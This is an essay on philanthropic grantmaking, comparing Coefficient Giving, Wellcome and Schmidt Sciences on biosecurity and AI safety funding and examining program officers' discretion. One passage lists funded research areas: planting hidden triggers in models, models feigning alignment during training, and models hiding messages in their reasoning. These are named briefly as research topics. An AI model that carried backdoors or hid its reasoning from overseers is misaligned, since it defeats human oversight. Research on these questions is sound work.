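It is much harder to tell whether a funder is good at this. Imagine a careless funder whose long shots have a 2 percent chance of success, which makes them worse than the safe grant. If it made ten of these grants, all ten would fail 82 percent of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore only weak evidence against either funder. After fifty failures the difference would be obvious, because the careful funder would fail that many times in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the careless one.

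Hits-based giving is easiest to defend when people can recognize a hit, as they can when a vaccine or a contraceptive pill works. Funders trying to prevent catastrophes through biosecurity and AI safety may never know whether they had one. If no engineered pandemic occurs in the next thirty years, nobody will know whether a particular grant prevented one. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for people who want to found AI safety organizations says that avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure". Program officers therefore have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether other researchers use a grantee's work or a government adopts its proposal.

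Expected value calculations can also lead a donor to give everything to one cause while being 90 percent confident that its main premise is false. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today and that, if they do, a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria. The expected value then favors preventing extinction by 100 to 1.

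Coefficient avoids this through what it calls worldview diversification: it divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on different moral and factual beliefs. Farm animal welfare, help for the global poor and the prevention of catastrophes can then all keep a budget even if one of them has the highest expected value. Staff can compare grants within a share by how much good they expect from each dollar, but no formula sets the size of each share, so the donors and senior staff have to use judgment. If an AI safety researcher's budget grew this year, that judgment was part of the reason, along with the merits of the proposal.

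Within each area, the funding bar depends in principle on the best grant the funder would otherwise make with the same money. A grant can do a lot of good and still fall below that bar, so Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting some good proposals.

The bar also affects whether Coefficient Giving enters a field. Since 2012 its staff have looked into hundreds of causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. They begin with a shallow investigation, doing some reading and interviewing a few experts. If the cause looks promising, someone writes a longer review, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes a few exploratory grants, mainly to find out whether the area has enough opportunities above the bar. Coefficient Giving then looks for a person to lead a fund, and stays out of some areas if it can't find the right one, even when the cause passes all three tests.

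A shortage of staff probably distorts the bar too. Coefficient says staff time is now the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. A $20 million grant that does 10 percent more good per dollar than the bar requires adds as much value as an extra $2 million spent at the bar. A $100,000 grant that does three times as much good per dollar as the bar requires adds the equivalent of $200,000. If both take the same number of hours to investigate, a grantmaker short of time should choose the large grant, even though the small one does far more good per dollar. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in about the first eight months of 2026, which roughly fits this reasoning. It has also passed some of its small grants to BlueDot Impact.

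### A biosecurity plan built on these tests

The method is clearest in biosecurity, because Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient's program, has explained his reasons in some detail. In August 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes at 1 to 3 percent. He also said that fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies that would cover the worst cases, and that the problem is very tractable.

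Wiblin asked Snyder-Beattie why he didn't work on AI instead. Snyder-Beattie replied that he doesn't think AI risk is more than about ten times as important as biological risk. He said that even if AI had a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, which is 10 to 30 times his estimate for biology, the neglect and tractability of biological risk could make up the difference.

Biosecurity grants could beat AI safety grants, but it is close. Donors gave AI safety about $566 million in 2025. They gave perhaps $85 million specifically to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, an estimate that adds only Coefficient's own increase to the rough 2024 total of $50 million. Biosecurity was therefore six or seven times more neglected. To beat AI safety on Snyder-Beattie's figures, a 1 percent increase in biosecurity funding would have to solve between 1.5 and 4.5 times as large a share of the problem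 as a 1 percent increase in AI safety funding. The case for biosecurity depends on whether he has a cheap plan that works.

The plan has four parts. Most of the defenses work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming, because even a cleverly designed microbe can't get through a good filter or survive the right chemicals.

Elastomeric respirators are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They last about 20 years in storage, and a wearer can use one for six months without changing the filter. Each reduces the wearer's exposure about a hundredfold, so if two people both wear one, exposure between them falls by a factor of about 10,000. At $10 each, they cost 50 cents per person per year of storage life. Snyder-Beattie suggested that philanthropists could stockpile 30 million for essential workers for $150 million to $300 million plus logistics.

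**Safer buildings.** Propylene glycol, a chemical used in fog machines, kills microbes in the air and appears to be very safe for people. American industry already makes enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space and much of its housing. In an extreme emergency, people could also use a furnace fan or leaf blower to push air through improvised filters into a room, so that clean air flows out and contaminated air can't flow in.

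**Early detection.** Some pathogens could spread for months before anyone falls ill, as HIV did for years. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could find an unfamiliar pathogen in wastewater. Coefficient funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is piloting this across the United States.

**Medical countermeasures.** Vaccines and drugs come last because the other measures are meant to protect people until these are ready. Snyder-Beattie's team believes that even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late against a fast pathogen, and that an attacker could design a microbe to evade it.

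Snyder-Beattie's equipment figures are roughly right. At $10 each, a mask for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over the masks' storage life. He put this at about 1 percent of the $10 billion a year for missile defense. The ratio is closer to 2 percent, not counting warehouses and delivery, but the masks would still cost far less than missile defense. He also said that healthcare workers dislike these masks because they look frightening and muffle speech, and that condensation builds up inside.

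The building measures are less certain. In 2025 his team was still hiring people to test them, and several of the plan's main projects had nobody working on them full time. This shortage of people supports the claim that the field is neglected, but it also means that few have tried to prove the plan wrong. The extinction estimate is even less certain, because there is no record of past extinctions to calculate it from, and the comparison with AI scales with that estimate.

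Because of how it measures importance, the team also gives low priority to attacks on agriculture: the United States has at least 18 months of stored food if animal feed is included. It takes a similar view of damage to the wider environment, since the atmosphere would hold roughly 1,000 years of oxygen even if all photosynthesis stopped. A funder who measured importance in expected deaths over the next twenty years might choose differently, because a crop failure that killed ten million people in poor countries would rank near the top of that list without threatening human extinction.

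### From calls for research to calls for founders

According to its description of its grant process, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees itself and only occasionally runs open calls. The calls are still useful evidence because staff state their preferences in writing there.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced about $40 million in funding over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to respond to it within two weeks and to make a final decision about two months after application. The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for this kind of funding.

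Eight of the 21 research areas had a star marking them as favorites, three had a dagger indicating a high bar, and ten had neither. Four of the starred areas involved attacking AI systems or their safeguards to find weaknesses, for example by planting a hidden trigger in a model and checking whether ordinary safety training removes it. Two more involved models that mislead people, either by pretending during training to share their developers' aims or by hiding messages in their written reasoning.

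Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its selection. It wanted ways to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control, and safety techniques that would still work on systems far more capable than people. Its staff were far from confident that any existing technique would work on those more capable systems, and thought the problem needed fundamental research.

Yet the three areas with a dagger included "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and conceptual work on the risks of very powerful AI. This is odd for an organization committed to hits-based giving, since the 2016 argument favors long shots such as an original approach to the hardest version of the problem. The staff may have expected many weak proposals that would take a long time to judge. If so, the high bar was a sensible way to ration their time, but it also shows that when hits-based grantmakers are busy, they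 accept uncertain results more readily than ideas they can't evaluate.

The call also set a higher bar for grants to start new research organizations than for other grants, but within eighteen months Coefficient was advertising for founders.

The biosecurity team opened its own call in 2026, with a deadline of May 11. It asked for expressions of interest of up to 500 words on preventing engineered biological threats or improving the response to them, and accepted applications from academics, companies, nonprofits and individuals. Coefficient Giving (2026) explained that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons, that AI systems might one day use biotechnology to cause harm themselves, and that well-meaning scientists could cause a disaster, for example by creating mirror bacteria.

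Mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, so the immune systems of people, animals and perhaps plants might fail to recognize them. Snyder-Beattie thinks the chance of catastrophe if someone released them is above 10 percent but probably below 80 percent. The US National Science Foundation had once put about $4 million into research towards making them. Protection against mirror bacteria is a clear case of a cause that nobody else had much reason to fund, because no existing disease created demand for it and the scientists closest to the subject had been interested in building the organisms.

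The biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026 across all its grants, and had already passed that amount by September. Coefficient Giving urged people to apply even with half-formed plans, saying that those with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask. The staff seem to worry more about missing a good idea than about wasting applicants' time, the usual worry for a funder with a high bar. A 500-word form limits the time that rejected applicants lose.

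Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, describes organizations that Coefficient Giving would like someone to create. *About Project Tailwind* argues that AI has "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares it with industries that have built safety institutions over time. Aviation, for example, has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Coefficient is also paying a bounty for referrals of successful founders.

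Founders can ask Coefficient Giving for three levels of funding. The first, $200,000 to $2 million, pays for 9 to 18 months of exploring an idea. The second, $2 million to $20 million, pays to launch an organization over the next 18 to 36 months. Coefficient will also consider $200 million or more for an outstanding team or an organization with a strong record. Founders whose idea goes well can apply for the next level after three months. This is similar to how venture capitalists invest, and it limits the cost of failure better than a single large grant because Coefficient commits most of the money only after the early work has shown progress. Coefficient funds both nonprofits and companies, but the companies generally have to be public-benefit corporations, which have a social purpose in their legal charter.

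According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each idea on the project's list has been endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. Listing an idea doesn't imply that nobody is working on it, so the test of neglect is much looser than the phrase about problems no one owns suggests. Founders can also propose their own ideas, and the staff say they expect the best founders to do so. But a founder who picks a listed idea already knows that someone at Coefficient believes in it, while a founder with a different idea has to find such a person. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission, and its software automatically removes those that don't concern catastrophic risk from AI or that appear to be AI-generated.

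### Wellcome: a health charity with expert committees

Wellcome has put more emphasis on vaccines than Snyder-Beattie's team, which treats them as the last line of defense. Wellcome helped to create the main international body for developing vaccines.

Wellcome's independence comes from its endowment, which was worth about £37 billion in 2024 and lets it plan over decades. A board of governors is responsible for the money, appoints the chief executive and approves the strategy, while an in-house team manages the investments. Wellcome's charitable purpose confines it to health, so it couldn't compare all causes and move its money to farm animals or AI policy if they seemed to deserve it more.

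The strategy Wellcome adopted in 2020 has four parts. Discovery research covers almost any basic question about life, health and wellbeing, and the other three parts concern infectious disease, mental health, and the effects of climate change on health. The importance of these areas clearly influenced the choice, but Wellcome doesn't rank them by a single measure of good done per dollar.

In discovery research, Wellcome lets applicants choose the question. A committee of outside scientists usually draws up a shortlist, specialists write reviews of the proposals, and the strongest candidates attend an interview. In the other three areas, Wellcome's staff do more to set the topics, through targeted calls and partnerships with governments and other foundations.

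Expert committees are good at catching technical mistakes, and they make it hard for one enthusiastic employee to push a weak project through. They can also be cautious, because a proposal that one reviewer loves and two dislike tends to lose to one that all three consider solid. A funder practicing hits-based giving would often back the divisive proposal. Wellcome seems to have recognized this problem, since in 2020 it set up a separate nonprofit, Wellcome Leap, to run riskier programs with tight deadlines. Leap started with $300 million and a former head of DARPA, the US military research agency, as its chief executive.

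Wellcome also helped found the vaccine coalition CEPI. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, candidate vaccines had already worked in animals, but companies had little reason to pay for large human trials of a vaccine for a rare disease of poor countries. In 2015 Jeremy Farrar, then Wellcome's director, and two vaccine scientists proposed a global fund to carry such vaccines through development. CEPI began work in 2017. Its other founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum. Wellcome pledged $100 million over five years.

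Farrar and his colleagues reached this conclusion without the three-factor formula, but the case meets its tests rather well. The disease was deadly, and the existing vaccine candidates were evidence that the problem was tractable. Hardly anyone was paying for the trials because the vaccines had no market, a gap that money could fill. Neglect did signal an opportunity here, and the case was convincing because the founders could explain why the field was neglected.

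None of the four parts of Wellcome's strategy is a biosecurity program as Coefficient uses the term. The $370 million a year that the 2024 estimate attributed to Wellcome mostly funded work on infection in general. Some of that work, especially on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance, would help in a deliberate attack, but little of it would help much against a mirror bacterium.

Wellcome doesn't appear to have an AI safety program, though it pays for health research that uses AI. Manifund doesn't include Wellcome among the thirteen main funders of AI safety, or among the dozen others it mentions but leaves out of the totals. Some of those others are very small, including a single $1 million grant round, so Manifund probably wouldn't have missed a program run by one of the richest foundations in the world. Wellcome could still support individual projects that matter for AI safety, such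 as safeguards for AI tools that design proteins, but it has no obvious program for a researcher who studies deceptive AI models.

### Schmidt Sciences: fixed topics for academics

Schmidt Sciences has a small AI safety program. In 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Manifund expects the program to give $20 million in 2026 and estimates that about two Schmidt Sciences staff members work on AI safety.

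The program is now called the Science of Trustworthy AI. It normally accepts proposals only during open calls, each of which covers one topic. Applicants are mainly university researchers. The foundation leaves less room for unexpected proposals than Coefficient does, but its calls give academics without personal contacts in the field a clear way to apply.

Schmidt Sciences ran three funding calls in 2026. The call on the science of trustworthy AI closed on May 17, the one on interpretability on May 26, and the one on the safety of systems with several AI agents on August 9. Schmidt Sciences ran the last call with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's philanthropic arm. The partners offered up to $10 million in total, in awards of up to $300,000 or of $300,000 to $1 million, over one to two years. The Waterloo project on multi-agent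 orchestrators, which has $412,500 from Coefficient over two years, would have fit the larger award size.

By November 1, 2026, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from any of the three calls. It had promised decisions on the first two in the summer, so some applicants had waited more than five months, compared with Open Philanthropy's 2025 target of two months. Schmidt Sciences may have told the winners privately. The program has had no named leader since Michael Belinsky left in July, midway through the process, and with such a small team, one departure could easily explain the delay.

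The program's five listed advisers include Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford; Ajeya Cotra, who has made AI safety grants for Open Philanthropy; and Mark Greaves, a vice president of Schmidt Sciences. Manifund doesn't say how much influence the advisers have over individual grants. If they help choose topics, a call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences may reflect some of the same views as one from Coefficient, even though the money comes from a different family.

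A call for proposals on a fixed topic limits some risk, because the foundation knows roughly what it will fund and can compare similar proposals. Individual projects can still fail, but each costs only a few hundred thousand dollars. The choice of topic is a greater risk, because if interpretability turned out to be a dead end, every grant from that call would lose much of its value.

### The three funders compared

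The entries on tolerance of failure are judgments based on each funder's procedures, because none of the three publishes a failure rate that would allow direct comparison.

| | Coefficient Giving | Wellcome | Schmidt Sciences (AI safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets topics** | Donors and senior staff choose causes; program officers choose priorities within them | Governors approve broad areas; applicants choose questions in discovery research; staff define more of the work on infectious disease, mental health and climate | Program staff, one call at a time, sometimes with partner funders |
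| **Who reviews** | Program officers and their managers | Outside specialists and expert committees, with staff | Program staff; the advisory board's part in individual grants is unclear |
| **Typical recipients** | Nonprofits, new organizations, universities, individuals and some companies | Universities, research institutes and international health partnerships | University researchers |
| **Tolerance of failure** | High in principle, especially for a trusted team; lower for ideas that staff find hard to judge | Moderate in committee-reviewed research; higher at Wellcome Leap | Moderate for single projects, which are small; a poor choice of topic would affect a whole call |

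## What a program officer decides

Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees, so a program officer first decides whom to talk to. Coefficient's public database lists funded projects but not those an officer heard about and chose not to pursue, although those choices also shape the field.

### From first contact to renewal

Many candidates reached program officers by word of mouth, according to Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, which she wrote in 2016 when she managed the grant process at Open Philanthropy. Officers searched for candidates when they wanted a specific project that nobody had proposed. They especially liked to fund very able people who had a reasonable idea and too little money, and they didn't worry much about whether the idea looked strong. They also liked to fill gaps in a field, for instance by paying for a panel of experts to report on American biodefense.

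A program officer's first conversation with an applicant usually takes about an hour. Open Philanthropy rarely asked for a formal proposal, because a short talk lets the officer drop a poor fit before the applicant has written much. The officer asks how much money the project needs, what it could achieve with more or less, and who else might pay. If another donor seems likely to contribute, the officer can offer only part of the sum and see whether the project raises the rest. In 2016 the officer also needed colleagues' agreement this early, so that applicants wouldn't spend weeks on a grant that senior staff already disliked.

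The program officer then investigates the potential grantee. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and published its reasoning because this was its largest biosecurity grant so far. Jaime Yassif, the program officer, talked several times with the center's leaders, read material they sent and asked other experts about its work. She considered the center one of the best biosecurity organizations in the world. But it relied heavily on US government grants and contracts, which took up its senior staff's time and made it less independent.

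The officer then writes up the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy based its view of the center largely on Yassif's opinion, and partly on a look at other organizations in the field. Its staff had not reviewed the center's publications exhaustively. When a grant relies this heavily on an officer's opinion, the people approving it are assessing the officer's judgment as much as the grantee.

The officer also works out what the money is for. The center could spend most of the $16 million as it chose, but it planned to put about a third of its total funding and staff time into global catastrophic risks, which mattered more to Open Philanthropy than to the center. The staff expected to keep discussing which projects to prioritize. Officers can also change the size of a plan. Coefficient Giving is proud that its grantmakers encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI to come back with bigger plans,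 and it urges grantees to consider higher salaries and more computing power.

In 2023, after a grant was approved, the paying foundation's checks and paperwork took 25 days for the median US nonprofit and 52 days for the median university before payment. After that, the officer mostly just checks in with the grantee. Open Philanthropy's staff had once expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant's performance, but they changed their approach as the first grants ended, as Davis explained in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018). For a renewal, the officer can also consider the grantee's results, and either recommends more money or lets the support end.

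### Reviewers, government managers and investors

A program officer sees the whole portfolio and can ask an applicant to change the plan before anyone judges it. A peer reviewer, by contrast, scores a finished proposal. Reviewers don't choose who applies, seldom see what else the money could fund, and usually have no role once the funder has decided. Goldstein and Kearney found in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) that the typical outside reviewer at ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, read only six proposals over several years.

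Program managers at most public agencies intervene little once a grant has started, according to Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020). ARPA-E is an exception, because its program directors design a program around a technical target and choose the projects, and the agency's staff can later abandon, shrink or expand them. In some ways the directors have more power than a program officer at Coefficient, who can't normally take back a grant that is going badly. But they have to publish a funding call and collect outside reviews, and they serve renewable three-year terms, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

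The comparison with venture capital has limits too. An investor owns part of each company, often has a say in running it, and eventually finds out what it was worth. A program officer deciding whether to renew a policy group's grant may have to rely mainly on what other people in the field think of the group's work.

### How much an officer may decide alone

In 2016 every grant needed approval from senior program staff or the leadership team, and for some grants a colleague was also assigned to question the case. Toner expected the checks to loosen as trust grew, until senior staff only spot-checked a claim or two. A year later the donors were still closely involved. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Projects, People and Processes* that he and Cari Tuna were the two people who signed off on grants.

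Open Philanthropy had by then adopted a rule it called 50/40/10 for each officer's portfolio. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of the officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to be able to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. An officer could give the last 10 percent even if nobody senior saw the case for it, provided that the grant didn't create serious risks for Open Philanthropy.

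Officers used that last 10 percent for things like conferences. In June 2018 Yassif investigated two grants totaling $169,600 for a biosecurity fellowship and a panel discussion at a synthetic biology meeting, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — SynBioBeta 2018 Meeting* (2018). The rule also helps senior staff judge an officer, because if the half of the portfolio they can follow looks good, they have some reason to trust the rest.

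By early 2025 the officer sent a write-up to senior leaders, who usually decided within one or two weeks. In 2026 Coefficient moved decisions closer to the grantmakers, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. The word "active" suggests that other people may still see the grant and object. The announcement does not specify who the second person is or whether the 50/40/10 rule still applies.

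Coefficient's main example of the faster process is a grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal and is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial grant of $10 million within 12 days of its first conversation with him, compared with the usual one to three months. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said that an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if the staff knew the organization well, while larger or more complicated grants could take more than six to nine months. A $10 million grant for a new institute might then have been one of the slower ones.

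Twelve days is long enough to ask mathematicians about Tsimerman and review a budget. The medal shows that he is good at mathematics, but it is much less informative about whether he can run an institute or whether the people he recruits will still be working on AI safety in five years. A longer investigation might not have answered those questions either. Calling the grant "initial" suggests that Coefficient expects to learn more before it gives again. The decision looks reasonable to the extent that the first $10 million is a test, and less so if the institute makes commitments it could keep only with a second grant.

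### Dollars per grantmaker

Coefficient has 217 staff, of whom 119 work on grants, including 43 AI grantmakers, according to Manifund. Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, an average of about $23 million per AI grantmaker, or roughly $13,000 for every hour each one works.

| Who counts as a grantmaker | People | Dollars per person, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the AI-focused grantmaking teams | 43 | $23 million |
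| Half of them, if the rest do research or support work | 21.5 | $47 million |
| The AI teams plus a share of operations and other support staff | 75 | $13 million |
| Biosecurity staff with program titles, plus the team's head (January to early September) | 7 | $21 million |

The first row makes three doubtful assumptions: that all 43 people investigate grants, that they worked there all year, and that the $1 billion covers the same work as their teams. The true figure would be higher if some were hired during the year or work on AI policy outside the $1 billion. The biosecurity row uses the job titles on Coefficient Giving's team page and the $150 million it had given by September, so the full-year figure will be higher. Many grants also last several years, so an officer doesn't have to allocate the same sum again every year.

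The number of grants matters as much as the money. Coefficient's public lists include 232 grants made in 2025 by the two funds that pay for most of its AI work, or between five and six for each of its 43 current staff. If it gave out $1 billion in grants of about $3.3 million, the average on the 2026 lists, each person would handle seven. The lists leave out some of the largest grants, so the true average is probably higher and the number per person lower. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 1, 2026, averaging about $7,200. Coefficient would need around 139,000 grants of that size to spend its AI budget.

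These figures help explain why an investigation might last 12 days. Suppose two more months of checking would cut the chance of wasting a $10 million grant from 30 to 20 percent. The checking is worth about $1 million. But two months of one officer's full-time work corresponds to almost $4 million of other grants, and if those would have done 25 percent more good per dollar than the funding bar requires, losing them also costs about $1 million. An officer with even better grants waiting should skip the extra checks. That conclusion would be wrong for a funder with plenty of staff and few good applicants.

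Coefficient said in September that it was hiring aggressively. By October 15 its careers page listed no open roles, though it still accepted expressions of interest. It may have been between hiring rounds.

### Warren Weaver and Paula Olsiewski

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932 to 1955. He thought the tools of physics and chemistry could transform biology, and he used the term "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938, when hardly anyone recognized the field. The historian Lily Kay estimates in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation put about $25 million into molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

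From January 1939, a Rockefeller grant also paid Max Perutz, a young chemist in Cambridge, England, to study hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. He worked out its structure around 1959 and shared a Nobel Prize in 1962. If Weaver's colleagues had judged the grant after three years, they would have had almost nothing to show the trustees. Weaver is the favorite example of people who believe in strong program officers, and he deserves to be, but people have forgotten the officers of the 1930s who backed fields that went nowhere.

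Paula Olsiewski oversaw the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's biosecurity program. The foundation's president, Ralph Gomory, led the program's creation two years before September 11, 2001. In Government Executive's *Ralph Gomory* (2004), he said that very few people were interested in bioterrorism at the time. An early $3.5 million grant went to a biodefense center at Johns Hopkins University. The program, which the foundation dates from 2000 to 2010, spent $44.1 million. That is $4.4 million a year, about a fifth of what each of Coefficient's AI grantmakers now handles, without adjusting for inflation.

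Olsiewski's team studied the field, found and vetted possible grantees, then invited proposals from a few of them, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013). They paid for a National Academies report on which biological experiments might be dangerous, and for work to stop people ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail. Partly because of this, the US government issued guidance on tracking such orders. They also worked with engineers on filtering the air in large buildings. Fifteen years after the program ended, Coefficient's biosecurity team was still looking for people to test that kind of protection.

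Sloan makes a bigger claim for the program, linking it to a rise of more than 2,000 percent in US government biodefense funding between 2000 and 2010. Most of that rise was surely a response to the anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001. The fullest history, Gronvall's *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (2012), is not independent of Sloan. Gronvall wrote it at a center that had been one of Sloan's main grantees, which also published it, and she dedicated it to Gomory and Olsiewski. The narrower claim about DNA orders is easier to believe because it is about a specific change and gives Sloan only part of the credit.

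The program ended because Sloan usually funds a subject for about ten years and then moves on, not because it had failed. Olsiewski went on to fund work on indoor microbes and synthetic biology. But few private donors replaced the program, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left biosecurity by 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity* surveyed the field and found only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which had spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011. Many of Sloan's grantees carried on, and the biodefense center, which had moved to Pittsburgh and later returned to Johns Hopkins, relied mostly on government funding.

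Yassif recommended $16 million for that center in 2017. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million and to free its staff from some government contracts. The grant came to $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of the new budget. In trying to make the center more independent of the government, the program officer had therefore made it heavily dependent on a single donor. The center probably still benefited, since most of the new money was unrestricted, but one foundation had already ended its support on schedule.

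Carnegie has since returned to the field. In March 2026, the Brown University Pandemic Center (2026) announced a Carnegie grant for work with African institutions on reducing biological threats.

### What happened when ARPA-E's directors overruled reviewers

ARPA-E collects outside experts' scores for proposals, but its program directors can ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the proposals the directors chose with those a funder would have chosen by score alone. They say theirs is the first quantitative study of individual discretion in choosing research projects.

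Goldstein and Kearney gathered 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of which had two to four reviews. For each program, they counted the funded projects and drew a line under the same number of top-scoring proposals. A program for electric car batteries, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so the line fell below the ninth-highest score. They called any funded project below the line "promoted", because a director had selected it despite its score.

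Among the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted by this measure. If the directors had paid no attention to scores, the share would have been close to 69 percent, the overall rejection rate. So they gave the reviewers some weight but often overruled them. When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. They liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even if another reviewer gave a low score.

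They also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative". With the average score held constant, a proposal was about 38 percentage points more likely to win funding if every reviewer used the word than if none did. But only 2 percent of reviews used it.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney mostly found no significant difference in whether projects had produced a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. Projects with a low minimum score were less likely to lead to a patent application, but with 15 comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

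The finding of "no significant difference" is weaker than it sounds. The promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the directors could have made publication much less likely or somewhat more likely. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, which might have done better than anything ARPA-E funded. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney invests for a firm that supports some companies with ARPA-E funding.

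Their 2020 study looked at what happens after selection, when ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project. Figures in the later paper suggest that the staff do make such changes. The average finished project began with a plan for 2.2 years and $2.1 million and ended at 2.7 years and $2.4 million. If a director can stop a weak project halfway, the agency loses less money when a risky choice fails. Part of ARPA-E's success with unusual projects may therefore come from managing them closely. Coefficient's officers don't manage projects this way; they give general support and check in twice a year.

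Other differences make the result hard to apply to AI safety or biosecurity. ARPA-E's directors read outside reviews of every proposal before overruling any of them, so the study compares a ranking with the judgment of people who had read the reviews. It provides no evidence about an officer who finds a grantee privately and asks a few trusted people for an opinion. ARPA-E programs also aim at stated technical targets, such as a cheaper battery. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies in fields where the existing innovation system works badly. Some technical AI safety research fits that description fairly well, but a campaign for a new law doesn't.

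The ARPA-E evidence counters the objection that officers with discretion to ignore expert scores will fill the portfolio with obviously weak projects, but it can't show that officers choose better than panels. Coefficient could learn more at little cost by asking outsiders to score a sample of proposals, letting its officers decide without seeing the scores, and comparing the results some years later.

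### The argument over discretion

Karnofsky argued for trusting officers because the final decision-makers, such as a rich couple or a board, can't follow every field they fund. An officer who has to convince them may recommend what is easiest to justify instead of what looks best. Scoring systems avoid that problem, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and a good project that the designers didn't foresee may not fit the criteria. He accepted that such systems suit funders who mainly want to avoid blame or bad work, as governments often do.

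An officer can also decide quickly and draw on what they know about people. Someone who has followed a field for years will have noticed who finishes what they start, which a proposal can't show. But Karnofsky also wrote that the only good way to evaluate a person seemed to be to work with them for a long time, which a 12-day decision about a stranger doesn't allow. He also warned that funders who look for generally impressive people will end up backing those who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular. A Fields medalist is impressive and has already succeeded, although the plan to move mathematicians into AI safety is unconventional.

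The usual complaint about discretion is that officers fund their friends, and Karnofsky conceded that heavy trust in individuals leaves room for choices based on relationships instead of merit. Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship for young biosecurity professionals partly because of Yassif's opinion, and disclosed that she had been a fellow herself in 2012. It also cited the program's strong reputation throughout the field. This overlap is not scandalous, because in a field with a few hundred people, anyone who knows enough to judge a program has probably attended it or worked with its staff. Favoritism is less of a risk than overlooking people outside an officer's network, since the officer's contacts are unlikely to mention people they have never met.

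Disclosing conflicts of interest helps a little. ARPA-E does more. It gives a proposal to a different director when the first has a conflict, and its public calls bring in applicants no director knows. Panels and regrantors spread the decision among more people but make it somewhat slower.

Applicants also complain that officers often don't explain refusals. After its 2026 biosecurity call closed, Coefficient Giving (2026) invited people to keep emailing proposals but warned that it would have a high bar and wouldn't answer every one. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the idea was bad or nobody had time to read it. Other funders may also take the silence as a judgment of the proposal.

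Even successful grants now come with little public reasoning. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote publicly about its reasons for each grant and the risks it saw, and Toner knew of no other foundation that shared as much. From 2017 it no longer did this for every grant. By November 2024, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) explained a $4 million grant in three sentences, one of which only named the program area. Writing takes time that officers could spend on grants, and publishing frank remarks about people can do real harm. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons for telling applicants nothing, since an officer could tick a box for "weak plan", "wrong team" or "good, but below our bar" in a few seconds.

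Grantees may also keep quiet about a funder's mistakes. Direct evidence is hard to find because withheld criticism leaves no record, but the incentive is obvious when one organization gives more than half the field's money and a typical renewal depends on two of its staff. Open Philanthropy had an anonymous feedback form on its website. Such a form protects someone with a general complaint, but a complaint about how an officer handled a particular project would reveal who wrote it. Grantees would be safer if an outside body collected and combined comments from many of them, and safer still if they had several funders to turn to.

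### When program officers leave

When a program officer leaves, the funder loses much of what it knew about its grantees. ARPA-E deliberately accepts this loss by giving its directors short terms. They have little reason to make safe choices to protect a long record, and each new director brings different contacts. A philanthropic officer may stay much longer, which gives grantees more stability, but an applicant the officer dislikes could wait a decade for someone else to consider their work.

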